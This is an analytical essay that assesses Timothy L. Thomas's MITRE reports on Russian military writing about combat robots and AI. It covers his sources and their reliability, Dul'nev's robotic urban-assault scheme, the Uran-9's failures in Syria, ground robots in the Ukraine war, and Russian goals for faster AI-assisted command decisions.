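# Timothy L. Thomas's Readings of Russian Military Writing on AI and Autonomous Weapons

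## Who Thomas is and how he reads Russian military sources

Timothy L. Thomas is an American analyst of Russian and Chinese military writing and a retired US Army officer. Between 2019 and 2021 he wrote a series of reports for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They summarise what Russian officers and military scientists were publishing about future war. The earlier reports mention robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in passing, and by 2021 these topics have chapters of their own. Thomas relied almost entirely on open sources (journals, speeches and newspapers), so the value of the reports depends on which texts he chose and how accurately he conveyed them.

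Thomas earned an engineering degree at West Point and specialized in the Soviet Union as an Army foreign area officer. According to *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas* (2017), a biography on the website of the US Congress, he directed Soviet studies at the US Army Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany, inspected Soviet tactical operations under a European security agreement, and served as a brigade intelligence officer and company commander in the 82nd Airborne Division. He also belonged to two Russian learned societies. *About Timothy Thomas*, an undated profile, says he left the Army as a lieutenant colonel in the summer of 1993 and worked for 27 years at the Foreign Military Studies Office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where the Army studies foreign militaries from open sources. He was still there in March 2017. One of his MITRE reports is dated November 2018, about 25 years after he left the Army,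 so the 27 years must include some in uniform.

### The reports for MITRE

US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, sponsored the more theoretical reports. In *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (January 2019), Thomas collected predictions that Russian officers and civilians had made between 2012 and 2018. Several of the predictions involve robots, but none involve AI, and Thomas remarks on its absence from the work of two forecasting specialists. *Russian Military Thought* (August 2019) is a longer handbook on how Russian officers reason. It mentions AI, alongside quantum computing, as a field that will leave room for new ideas. According to MITRE's summary, the handbook is meant to teach analysts which factors a Russian staff officer weighs.

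*Russian combat capabilities for 2020* (December 2019) covers Syria, manoeuvre in space and electronic warfare, but has no section on AI. The section on Syria came out separately as *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (June 2020). Its lessons include the use of drones and ground robots, and the defence of Russian bases against hostile drones.

The US Army Futures and Concepts Center, which studies what the Army will need in future wars, sponsored the reports on weapons. Thomas finished *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* in July 2020, and MITRE issued it in October as *Advanced Weaponry and Russian Military Art of War*. It draws lessons for American plans to fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace at once. It covers robots partly as targets, because Russian authors had discussed how to train electronic-warfare specialists to break the control systems of foreign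 robots. *Russia's Conduct of War* (January 2021) condenses the whole programme into sections of three or four pages for analysts and commanders, with Part Ten on robotics and Part Eleven on AI and quantum computing. *Russian Robotics* (February 2021) is a fuller survey of how Russian authors define robots and want to use them. It appears to be Thomas's last publication on the subject.

### The Russian texts and their authority

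Three periodicals supply most of the articles. *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought) is the Defence Ministry's journal of military theory. The Journal of the Academy of Military Science carries similar work and generals' speeches from the Academy's meetings. *Armeiskii Sbornik* (Army Journal) is a ministry monthly on tactics, training and equipment. *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications* (Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, 2021) describes the first two as the ministry's flagship journals and the most prominent public outlets for scholarly military thinking in Russia, though the articles in them are still arguments rather than orders.

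The speeches of Valery Gerasimov, who headed the Russian General Staff throughout these years, carry more weight because he could direct research as well as comment on it. In 2013 he asked the Academy's members what contemporary war was, what the armed forces should prepare for and how the state should arm them. Thomas presents much of the later journal literature as their answer. When Gerasimov in 2018 listed robot technology among the features of future war, he was telling the research institutes what to study.

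Newspapers and broadcasts rank lowest. Thomas draws on *Red Star*, the ministry's newspaper, and the *Military-Industrial Courier*, a weekly. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson considered the *Courier* but dropped it when they excluded publications that were too popular in tone or off their topic. Thomas is less strict. His list of robot definitions includes some from a 1991 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, a Soviet technical dictionary, a newspaper's round table of experts and an interview on the radio station Ekho Moskvy, and he gives them all roughly equal weight.

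Thomas had once been more explicit about rank. In *Thinking Like A Russian Officer* (2016), written at Fort Leavenworth, he sorted 45 articles into four groups by the standing of their authors. The first group was Gerasimov and two other very senior generals. The second was S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, a retired colonel and a retired general who wrote together on strategy and future war. The third was another pair of regular contributors, and the fourth "basically includes everyone else." He also noted where an article appeared in its issue, since editors put the important ones first. *Russian Robotics* relies on P. A. Dul'nev for its account of armed ground robots, and Thomas had placed him in the fourth group in 2016. Dul'nev may well know more about robots than Gerasimov does, but his articles are weaker evidence of what the General Staff has decided.

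### From article to warning

Thomas's treatment of Gerasimov's 2018 address to the Academy shows how he works. The Academy's journal printed the speech, and Harold Orenstein, a translator in Leavenworth whom Thomas repeatedly thanks in his reports, translated it into English. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas then summarised it closely, with a page reference for nearly every statement, and picked out what was relevant to the standing categories of Russian military theory. The speech contains a forecast (more participants in conflicts and less time to prepare), a call to study how forces should fight given that forecast, and a list of targets. Thomas ends by advising his sponsor that Western analysts should develop counters.

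Four of those categories recur throughout his work.

- **Forecasting.** A Soviet book of 1975 by Yu. V. Chuyev and Yu. B. Mikhaylov, which Thomas uses as his starting point, separates a forecast, "what may occur", from a plan, "what is supposed to occur". Forecasts for the next five years should be precise. Those for more than ten years ahead give only general directions. One branch, military-technical forecasting, deals with the likely characteristics of future weapons, and most Russian writing on robots and AI would seem to belong there.
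- **Forms and methods.** A form is the organisational side of military action: an operation, a battle or a strike, with its aim, scale and timing. A method is the way troops carry out their task, including the sequence of actions and the techniques. Gerasimov used the phrase eleven times in his 2013 speech and, Thomas complains, hardly anyone in the West commented.
- **Correlation of forces.** The Soviet military encyclopedia calls this "an objective indicator of the combat power of opposing forces". Staffs work it out by comparing the numbers and quality of troops and weapons on both sides, at every level from a single sector to a whole theatre. Some Soviet theorists also counted the commander's skill.
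- **Initial period of war.** This covers the opening operations, which the two sides fight with forces already in position, either to win their first strategic objectives or to prepare the way for the main forces. The disaster of 1941 gave the subject its hold on Soviet officers. Their successors expect cyber attack and electronic warfare to make the opening more decisive still.

A Russian officer therefore asks of a new machine what it may do to war, which units should have it, how it changes the balance, and whether it helps the side that moves first. Thomas wants his readers to start from those questions because he thinks Western analysts too often start from their own. He calls this mirror-imaging, and his examples are "hybrid" war, the "grey zone" and "anti-access/area denial" (A2AD), the Western name for keeping an enemy out of a region with long-range weapons. An analyst who searches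 Russian journals for these concepts will find something that resembles them and miss what the Russian writers were discussing. Thomas's reasoning is good, but he does not always follow it himself. The sixth chapter of the same handbook is titled "Connecting GPS Interference with Russia's A2AD Concept".

### How far to trust the method

The best result of Thomas's method concerns the term "new-generation warfare", which Chekinov and Bogdanov used in a 2013 article that drew wide attention in the West. By 2016 Thomas had noticed that Gerasimov never used the term and that Chekinov and Bogdanov had switched to "new-type" war, probably to match a senior general's wording. *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (2020) reports that they had abandoned the older term completely by 2017. They then stopped publishing, with no explanation. Only someone who read the journals year after year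 would have caught this change, which shows the risk of treating one famous article as Russian doctrine.

Other scholars value him for this kind of coverage. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson call his 2019 forecasting article in the US Army's *Military Review* important and summarise it without objection. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites his 2016 work on the new concepts of war. Both studies endorse his usefulness as a guide to the literature, but neither examines how he handles his sources.

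Specialists differ on whether this literature predicts what Russia does. The NATO Defense College points to Burenok, who wrote on military AI in *Voennaya Mysl* in April 2021. More than a decade earlier, he had led research on using precision strikes to control escalation, an idea that later entered Russian doctrine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* likewise argues that General Staff leaders encouraged the theorists and that their ideas influenced Russia's conventional forces. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, however, see "no necessary link" between visions of future war and military decisions, because political rivalries, old habits and the arms industry's interests all interfere. Puranen and Kukkola find that the defense ministry kept preparing for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence while more futuristic ideas appeared in the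 journals. Burenok's case shows that an article can be an early sign of policy, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and none of these specialists counts the ideas that never became policy.

Thomas's summaries sometimes blur the important distinction between proposals, forecasts and plans. In January 2019 he reported that V. V. Kruglov, a reserve major general, had recommended new forecasts of war every three to six months. That August, the introduction to *Russian Military Thought* still described this as a recommendation, but gave the interval as three to five months. In the next chapter Thomas writes, with no footnote, that Russian leaders now make such forecasts every four to six months. He may have had another source, but he seems to have presented one officer's advice as state practice.

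*Russian Robotics* includes a similar claim that robots should make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Thomas cites a 2017 article in *Armeiskii Sbornik* in a footnote, but does not make clear whether the ministry had set a target or the article's author was guessing. He is more careful elsewhere in the report, where he labels one officer's design for a robot battalion as "proposed".

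A harder problem is that Russian authors often describe what an aggressor, meaning the West, will do to Russia. In 2016 Thomas asked whether such passages were really about Western conduct or, as in Soviet times, about Russia's own plans attributed to the West. He answered that Russian actions mimic most of what the authors describe, which is plausible but makes it easy to mistake a Russian fear for a Russian intention. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2012 that "the aggressor country" would probably launch a wide information operation in peacetime. Thomas quotes this in 2019 and infers that Russia would be more likely to act first than to respond. In the 2020 commentary he cites the same page of their article, but describes a wide information and reconnaissance operation as a way to mislead an opponent about *Russia's* readiness.

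The 2019 paraphrase distorts the definition of the initial period of war in the same direction. The two authors wrote of operations by forces "deployed before the start of the war", but in the paraphrase the operations themselves take place before the war starts. This makes the concept sound much more like a doctrine of striking first. Thomas has other evidence for Russian interest in pre-emption, including Gerasimov's own speeches, but this definition is not evidence for it.

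Part Three of *Russia's Conduct of War* uses Western sources, although the report states that "only Russian sources are used". It quotes Putin's remark about hitting first in a street fight from a book by the British analyst Keir Giles, and it takes its account of Russian hacking from two articles in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Giles citation is harmless, since the words are Putin's. The newspaper articles matter more, because Thomas uses American officials' descriptions of Russian hacking to show the Russian theory in practice, so this part of his argument rests on Western reporting.

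Thomas acknowledges that the only first-hand commentary on Russia's campaign in Syria came from media under Russian or Syrian control. Officers writing in those outlets had good reason to report that the new equipment worked. Thomas still concludes that the experience will "undoubtedly" make Russia's military a stronger adversary.

A reader can find most of these slips without knowing Russian, because Thomas quotes at length, gives page numbers and returns to the same articles across his reports. The footnote to a claim about robots or AI usually gives the original author and publication, details that the main text often omits.

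## What Russian authors want robots to do in battle

Russian military writers use the word "robot" broadly, for drones as well as ground vehicles, and most of the machines they describe still need a soldier to control them remotely. They call such a machine, together with its control post, sensors and weapons, a "robotic complex" (RTK in Russian). In *Russian Robotics*, Thomas collects definitions from 1983 to 2019. Over that period, Russian authors came to expect much more of a robot.

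The *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* of 1983 described a robot as an automatic machine with sensors, a control unit and moving parts, which could act purposefully as conditions changed and do some or all of a human operator's work. In 1991 Colonel A. A. Korabelnikov counted as robots both machines that a soldier operates directly and machines that follow built-in instructions. In 2016 a newspaper's panel of experts divided robots into three generations: remote-controlled devices, which were the most widespread, then semi-autonomous ones, then autonomous ones that would have to learn for themselves. The panel thought it sensible to reserve the word "robot" for systems with AI and high or total independence.

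Dul'nev and three co-authors took that step in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2019. They define a robot as a complex technical system with AI that "functions independently of a human being". It can carry out any of its built-in functions by following an algorithm that it has created itself, which takes account of its own condition and its surroundings. They then divide robotic complexes into three kinds:

- A programmed robot follows a strict program that its designers set beforehand.
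- An adaptive robot adjusts itself as conditions change, partly by drawing on a set of known situations.
- An intelligent robot organises its own actions in real combat, while a human supervises passively and perhaps makes some decisions about the operation.

Hardly any Russian robot of 2019 met this definition. The same article names five armed machines as Russia's strike robots, and all of them depended on human operators. Thomas writes that full autonomy "appears to be a goal but not a current capability", but he does not note that the definition describes this goal. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study from an Estonian think tank, finds Russian writers less concerned with terminology than Western ones. It adds that the Russians had not specified how much autonomy they wanted, or for which military functions. The variety in Thomas's collection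 seems to support this.

### Robots that carry weapons

Dul'nev and his co-authors list five tasks that they think the United States gives to robots: improving the operator's situational awareness, lightening the soldier's load, improving logistics, helping forces manoeuvre, and providing protection and fire support. They consider all five important, but Russia's priority is to robotise equipment and "first and foremost, on-board fire resources", meaning guns and missiles.

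The authors' five examples of robots are the Vikhr, Uran-9, Soratnik, Nerekhta and Platforma-M. The Vikhr weighs nearly 15 tonnes, uses the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle and can carry a 30 mm or 57 mm cannon. The Platforma-M has a machine gun and four anti-tank grenade launchers. The authors also insist that robots should add new functions to the army and not duplicate its existing weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the examples, since most of these guns and missiles already equip crewed vehicles, and the robots differ mainly in having no crew inside.

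The concept for military robots that the General Staff approved in 2014 aims both to make missions more effective and to reduce losses, and Gerasimov gave the same two reasons in 2017. Allik and colleagues therefore seem to exaggerate when they contrast a Western wish to save soldiers' lives with a Russian wish for greater effect in combat. They cite a 2015 Russian newspaper article which argued that a robotic infantry company could have seven times the firepower and operate three times faster, though they warn against taking the numbers literally.

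Thomas found that five of Gerasimov's seven addresses to the Academy of Military Science mention robotics. In 2013 Gerasimov remarked that robots were entering military affairs, and in 2014 he asked for special attention to them. In 2019 he singled out military robots, especially drones, as a direction for strategy. Thomas concedes that Gerasimov offered nothing specific beyond the growing importance of drones, but expects his focus on robotics to lead "undoubtedly" to new assessments of the correlation of forces. The speeches are good evidence that the General Staff wanted drones, but little evidence that it shared Dul'nev's enthusiasm for armed ground vehicles.

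### Sychev's four principles

S. A. Sychev, who co-wrote the 2019 definition, published four principles that year for units that combine robots with crewed equipment. The principles have difficult names but are fairly simple.

"Functional inequality and imbalance" means using robots to gain an advantage over an enemy whose technology is as good or better. Robots can take on tasks in which many soldiers would die, or go where soldiers cannot. The Skarabey, a nearly silent wheeled robot 15 centimetres high, searches tunnels and was reportedly tested by Russia in Syria.

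Under "structural and functional reconfiguration", a commander can regroup the machines and change their jobs during a task. If the enemy destroyed a unit's scout robots, for example, the commander could send a fire-support robot to scout in their place.

The principle of "integration" covers combining several functions in one formation. Sychev's example is a reconnaissance-strike complex, which joins sensors, command and weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. The robots also share information, so the group copes better when a system on one robot fails.

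"Synchronization" leaves coordination to software, which forecasts threats, warns the robots and updates their priorities. If one robot detected an anti-tank missile team, the software would alert the others and might move that team to the top of the target list.

A commander could apply the first principle with a single remote-controlled machine. The other three require robots to exchange data reliably. In 2017, Dul'nev had explained why Russian robots could not yet do this.

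### Dul'nev's assault on a town

Dul'nev gives that explanation in an article on storming a town, which Thomas summarised in his 2020 report on Syria and again in both of his 2021 reports. Urban fighting is difficult, Dul'nev argues, because it takes place at close quarters in streets, on several floors, on roofs and underground, and breaks up into isolated battles without a continuous front. Attackers take most of their losses when capturing buildings, so he wants robots to go first. His force is a battalion-sized detachment with two or three company-sized assault groups. It needs six classes of machine, which he thinks Russia should develop.

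| Class | Weight or protection | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Armour like a tank's | Destroy well-protected positions and get through mixed minefields with a bulldozer blade |
| Medium | Armour like an infantry fighting vehicle's | Cover the flanks, hold captured areas and support the heavy robots with fire |
| Light, first type | Up to 1,000 kg, proof against small arms | Destroy unarmoured vehicles and defend command posts |
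| Light, second type | Up to 300 kg, proof against shrapnel | Observe the enemy and the terrain by video and sound |
| Transport | Up to 100 kg | Support the assault troops, for example with explosives |
| Drones | Multicopters and small aeroplanes | Reconnoitre and destroy small targets |

Light robots and armed drones open the attack by finding and destroying mortars and heavy machine guns, while other drones watch from further away. Artillery then covers the heavy robots as they advance and fire directly at the defenders. Robots also clear passages through the obstacles. Behind them, medium and light robots give covering fire, first for the heavy robots and then for remote-controlled platforms that carry explosives to their targets. Finally, the medium and light robots sweep the captured position.

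Dul'nev admits that the available technology could not do this. The reconnaissance robots and drones could not detect underground passages or identify obstacles in detail, especially mixed minefields. Each model had its own control system, which made it hard for the subgroups to cooperate. The force also needed communications the enemy could not jam, software the enemy could not tamper with, equipment for telling friend from foe, and a way to keep Russia's own jammers from disrupting its robots. Because the army lacked all of this, the scheme is best read as a list of requirements for a robotic assault force.

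Thomas presents it as a proposal too, but then writes that "more dramatic changes to field manuals" followed. The changes he describes were also a proposal, by three authors who wanted to amend one article of the ground forces' manual in 2018. The assault team they proposed has three infantry platoons, a tank platoon, engineers and a mine-clearing vehicle. It has no robot unit, although they expected robots to help with reconnaissance and sometimes to engage the enemy.

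Engineers writing in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2019 proposed a more modest plan that usually gives each assault party one robot. The robot follows the tanks and moves to the front when they meet an obstacle. Its bulldozer blade clears obstacles up to 1.5 metres high, an excavator bucket helps with higher ones, and a hydraulic hammer breaks strong masonry. This plan seems much more practical, since a single robot doesn't have to coordinate with others.

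Unikum, a control system for groups of robots, was meant to remove the need for one operator per machine. According to the 2019 article by Dul'nev and his co-authors, it can control ten robots at once, assign their roles, send them to favourable positions and search for targets, while an operator remains responsible for the attack. In his conclusions, Thomas says Unikum will affect the correlation of forces, but he doesn't mention the operator. He cites no field trial in which Unikum controlled ten robots, with or without jamming.

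### Forecasts, claims and records

Thomas reports many figures and rarely comments on how reliable they are.

| Figure | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robots to reach 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025 | *Armeiskii Sbornik*, 2017 | Forecast |
| Personnel losses 30 to 35 percent lower in dangerous engineering tasks | *Voennaya Mysl*, 2019 | Claim about expected benefits |
| One Unikum system controls ten robots | *Voennaya Mysl*, 2019 | Claim about capability |
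| At least 600 drone failures under warranty in five years, 80 percent of them from defective commercial components | *Voennaya Mysl*, 2018 | Record |
| 23 Russian drones shot down in Syria | Russian aviation website, 2019 | Press report of a record |

Allik and colleagues quote a Russian author who wrote in 2016 that the *US* armed forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. The Russian forecast of 30 percent appeared a year later, with an earlier target date. This may be a coincidence, or a belief about American plans may have turned into an expectation about Russian ones. The forecast is hard to check because the result depends heavily on whether small drones count as equipment.

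The failure figures are the most useful of the set, since officers had little reason to invent them. Design faults caused 9 percent of the failures and assembly faults 3 percent. The article also reports that up to 80 percent of drone components came from abroad, which made repairs difficult. This figure is separate from the 80 percent of failures. Thomas then repeats a list of "main reasons" that includes poor maintenance and badly trained personnel, but he does not explain how these fit with a breakdown that attributes most failures to components. He also does not give the size of the drone fleet, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the 600 failures.

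Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu put the number of drones operating in Syria at up to 70 a day, so 23 drone losses over the campaign would be few. The opponents had little air defence compared with a state's army.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Syria was also where the Uran-9, the best known of the strike robots, was first tested in combat. In *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018), Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian unmanned systems, describes what went wrong. He relies on an April 2018 conference talk by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute.

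The designers had intended operators to control the robot from up to three kilometres away, but among low-rise buildings the range was only 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sights could not identify targets beyond two kilometres, the cannon fired late or failed to fire, and the robot had to stop before shooting. The rollers and suspension also had faults. Anisimov concluded that robots of this kind would be unable to fight effectively for the next 10 to 15 years. He suggested using them alongside other forces against fixed, fortified positions, and preferably only once.

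This account comes from one talk, and Bendett adds "if true". It is fairly credible, though, because Anisimov was describing his own ministry's equipment and gave specific numbers. It also counts heavily against Dul'nev's scheme, because the control range fell sharply among buildings, where he wanted robots to lead.

Thomas's appendix lists several of these failures, which he took from a Russian newspaper. His main text, however, describes the Uran-9 in Syria only as a reconnaissance robot, tank-killer and source of fire support, and his shorter January report omits the failures. He also suggests that "perhaps many" of the problems Russian authors had identified in 2015, such as control limited to line of sight, had since been solved, although the failures in his appendix gave him reason to doubt this.

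The army persisted with its combat robots. According to the defence publisher Janes (2021), the commander of the ground forces announced that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta would enter service in 2022, and that large-scale tests of the Uran-9 that year would help to decide how many to buy. The announcement came before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### What Russia has used in Ukraine

In *To Robot or Not to Robot?*, written four months into the invasion, Bendett (2022) reviewed prewar analysis of Russian robotics, including his own. Russia's use of drones was weak at first, but by June its troops were flying them almost around the clock. They used military models such as the Orlan-10 and Eleron-3, and commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI, to find targets and direct artillery. Most ground robots were still in development or testing. Bendett names two in Ukraine, the mine-clearing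 Uran-6 and the small Kobra, neither of which is one of Dul'nev's strike robots.

Thomas's treatment of drones has held up well. He gave them far more space than any other kind of robot, and he described how Russian forces had rehearsed using them in layers, with one drone scouting, a second jamming and a third relaying data. He was less alert to how cheap they would be. In his account, it was insurgents in Syria who bought or assembled retail drones. A few years later, Russian soldiers were flying them too.

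Bendett argues that the analysts had understood Russia's commitment to robotics, even if manufacturers' announcements were sometimes exaggerated. This is a fair defence, but it applies more to their reading of Russia's intentions than to their reading of its performance. He also criticises the evidence because Russian media described exercises in which the drones always found the enemy and the enemy rarely fought back. Thomas drew on many such reports, but he did notice signs of trouble, including a Russian official's admission that drones in Syria had met "unexpected resistance from electronic warfare systems".

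By 2026 ground robots had become common, though mostly not for the purpose Dul'nev had put first. Koshelenko's *NYT* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a *New York Times* report, describes both sides using more of them. The robots carried food and ammunition, evacuated the wounded, laid mines and held ground by fire, in thousands of missions a month. Some had even stormed and captured trenches, well before Anisimov's 10 to 15 years had passed.

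Ukrainian figures for Russian losses suggest how many ground robots Russia uses, although they conflict. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs. An enemy's claims deserve caution, but on either count Russia has fielded thousands of ground robots.

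The best-known ground robot is the Kurier, and newer designs also suit support work. Sputnik's *Rostec Rolls Out Enhanced Depesha-MK Robotic System* (2026) describes a robot with a larger cargo compartment that can tow heavier trailers, and Militarnyi's *Russia Develops Tracked Titan UGV Equipped With Roller-Type Mine-Clearing Devices* (2026) reports a new machine for opening paths through minefields. Dul'nev's list of American tasks included logistics. Thomas had material on logistics too, including a Russian platform for taking ammunition and food to the front and bringing casualties back, but he included it only in his catalogue of robots. He followed his sources' priorities, which for ground robots were a poor guide to what the army would need most.

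Thomas was right to note the imported parts. InformNapalm's *Kurier UGV* (2026), an investigation by a Ukrainian volunteer group, links the Kurier's developers to Chinese electronics, batteries and suppliers. Eight years after the warning in *Voennaya Mysl*, Russia still seems to depend on foreign components, now for its ground robots.

In late 2026 Ukraine attempted something close to Dul'nev's assault. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack. One battle does not settle whether such assaults can work, and Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. But the defeat exposes a gap in the 2017 scheme, which, as Thomas summarises it, gives the attackers drones but no defence against the enemy's. Russia is now testing the Kurier 2.0 as a mobile air-defence vehicle, according to Lenta.ru's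 *Robot "Kurier" stanet mobilnym sredstvom PVO* (2026).

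## AI in command and the speed of decisions

Russian officers want AI in their headquarters as well as in their machines, because a commander who understands the battlefield sooner can strike sooner. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas's chapter on AI is related to Part Five, on disrupting an enemy's command, and Part Six, on strike systems, which help explain why speed matters so much to these officers.

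### Putin's remarks of 2017 and 2025

Thomas justifies his attention to Russian AI with a remark that Vladimir Putin made on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin was speaking to schoolchildren at a careers event in the Yaroslavl region on the first day of the school year, and more than a million children were expected to watch online. His opening remarks were about choosing a profession and keeping up with countries that had more people or better technology, and did not mention AI.

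Besides his famous line about AI, Putin said that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and that Russia, if it took the lead, would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology, as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Thomas leaves this out. Putin may not have meant the offer, since a country that is behind gives up little by promising to share, but the full remark sounds much less like a plan for domination. Thomas's footnote also credits "Russia Today on Sputnik", though the headline comes from RT's *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'* (2017). This mix-up is harmless because both outlets belong to the Russian state.

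The line is also a poor guide to policy. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, notes that analysts often quote it to explain Russia's military AI as part of a race with the United States and China. She accepts that competition is one motive, but also cites Russia's very long border, its shrinking pool of soldiers, a smaller budget than its rivals', and the belief that a great power must master the leading technology of its day. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, contrast the line with Russia's large lag behind the United States and China. State-owned firms ran Russia's AI development, and the government kept Yandex, the country's largest technology company, out of the planning because it distrusted the company.

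Thomas opens his chapter with the national AI strategy, which Putin approved in October 2019, but it is not much better as evidence about the army. CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes goals for 2024 and 2030 meant to make Russia a leading AI power. The strategy defines AI as a set of technologies that simulate human cognitive functions, including learning, with results at least comparable to a person's. Its aims are mainly civilian. It includes robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles only as related fields, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Puranen and Kukkola write that the Defence Ministry adopted its own concept for the use of AI in 2022, after Thomas's reports had appeared.

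Putin's remarks of 23 April 2025 would have served Thomas better. In the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he asks for more Russian software and AI in "comprehensive automated battle command systems" and says that whoever first uses AI in the military sphere will "have huge advantages on the battlefield". He also wants a constellation of satellites for reconnaissance and jam-resistant communications, so that the forces can complete a real-time command system. This time he was addressing the officials responsible for arming the forces, and he named a use for AI. The remarks are good evidence that he wanted such a system and that Russia had not yet completed one.

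### From sensor to strike

Thomas never sets out how AI would speed up a strike from beginning to end, but his material covers each step:

1. Sensors on drones, ground robots and satellites collect images, radar returns and radio signals. In 2020 a Russian company was developing a compact radar for drones and robots.
2. Software processes the data. A neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, can pick out a gun or a vehicle in an image, and other programs combine the reports into one picture.
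3. A forecasting program estimates what the enemy will do next.
4. A decision program compares possible responses and proposes one, such as which target to hit first and with what.
5. The command system sends the target's position to a weapon, which fires, and the sensors check the result.

For the third step, Thomas relies on a 2019 article in *Voennaya Mysl* by Ye. O. Bukharov and V. R. Polyakov. They reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of the usual prediction methods and proposed using neural networks instead, which they said process data quickly, can build complicated models, and can handle data that was not in their training set. But a network that can recognise a tank missing from its training data may still fail when an enemy changes its whole way of fighting.

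The fourth step is the most contentious. Major General O. V. Maslennikov, then head of the Defence Ministry's information systems department, and three co-authors wrote about digitising the armed forces in the same journal that year. Thomas paraphrases them as saying that making and forming decisions "are the prerogatives of machines or AI systems". He gives no context, so readers cannot tell whether they meant existing systems, future ones or a trend abroad. This is frustrating because Maslennikov was well placed to know.

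Thomas names two places where the ministry was working on the technology. The first is ERA, a military research centre at Anapa on the Black Sea, which opened in 2018 and has more than 40 laboratories. Thomas lists eight fields of research there, including robotics, artificial vision and pattern recognition, and names AI as one of six planned additions. However, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *'Special Outsider'* (2019) already includes AI in the first of the eight fields, alongside automated control systems. AI may have become a separate field later, since an August 2020 article that Thomas also cites lists it among the fields added that year.

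The second is Kashtan (Chestnut), a project to build an experimental system for developing and training deep neural networks, which other engineers would then put into military equipment. Russian media reported the project in April 2020, with a small budget of 390 million roubles, then roughly $5 million.

Thomas concludes from ERA's list of fields that Russia was seriously committed to a military able to compete with any other. The list shows where the government hoped to make progress, but it gives little evidence of whether it had made any.

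### Gerasimov's figures

The only figures for faster decisions come from Gerasimov's 2018 speech. He said work was under way on an automated reconnaissance-strike system shared by all the services. The system was meant to shorten the decision cycle, from reconnaissance to the destruction of the target, by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and improve precision by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Thomas accurately quotes this as a goal. In the quoted passage, Gerasimov speaks of automation and does not mention AI.

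Suppose the cycle takes 20 minutes. Making it 2 to 2.5 times faster would cut it to between 8 and 10 minutes. A rocket launcher that moves 12 minutes after a drone spots it would escape the old system but probably not the new one. A launcher that moves after five minutes would escape either system, while a bridge can't move, so the slower system could also hit it. The faster cycle therefore helps mainly against targets that stay in place for longer than 8 to 10 minutes but less than 20.

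AI could supply only part of this gain. If analysis and decision took 8 of the 20 minutes, and sending orders, aiming and the missile's flight took the other 12, then even an instant decision would leave a 12-minute cycle. That is about 1.7 times shorter, short of Gerasimov's goal, so Russia would also have to improve its communications and weapons.

Gerasimov did not define precision. If he meant a weapon's average miss distance, a distance of 30 metres, for example, would fall to between 15 and 20. He gave no starting value for either figure, so nobody outside the General Staff can check whether Russia has reached them.

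His goals are modest compared with some claims in the journal literature. Puranen and Kukkola cite Russian authors who think AI might make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, and they list a revolutionary change in military power among the core assumptions of the Russian debate. According to Chatham House (2021), however, Russians mostly discuss AI as a way to strengthen existing methods of war, an evolutionary approach. The General Staff's figures fit the Chatham House reading better.

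### Slowing the opponent

A side can also gain time by slowing its opponent. Russian officers use the term disorganization for breaking the enemy's ability to command through jamming, cyber means, deception or fire. In 2017, Major General Yuriy Lastochkin, who commanded Russia's electronic-warfare troops, and three co-authors proposed ranking it first among the troops' methods. In 2018 he said the primary goal of electronic warfare was to disorganize the enemy's command and weaken its reconnaissance and weapons. Thomas lists methods ranging from burning out circuits with electromagnetic radiation to corrupting databases and feeding false information to enemy staffs.

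A 2017 article in *Voennaya Mysl* describes the sequence of attack. At the start of an operation, jamming and fire together strike the command posts of the enemy's leading brigades, while jamming alone strikes the command of its artillery. Later strikes target the second echelon and the reserves. According to a Russian newspaper, the army rehearsed a mass electronic strike for the first time in the Vostok 2018 exercise.

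In 2019, other officers proposed including the effect of disorganization in staff calculations of the correlation of forces. A staff would first calculate an enemy formation's real strength, then reduce that figure according to whether the formation's command was disrupted, upset or utterly disabled, even if it had lost no tanks.

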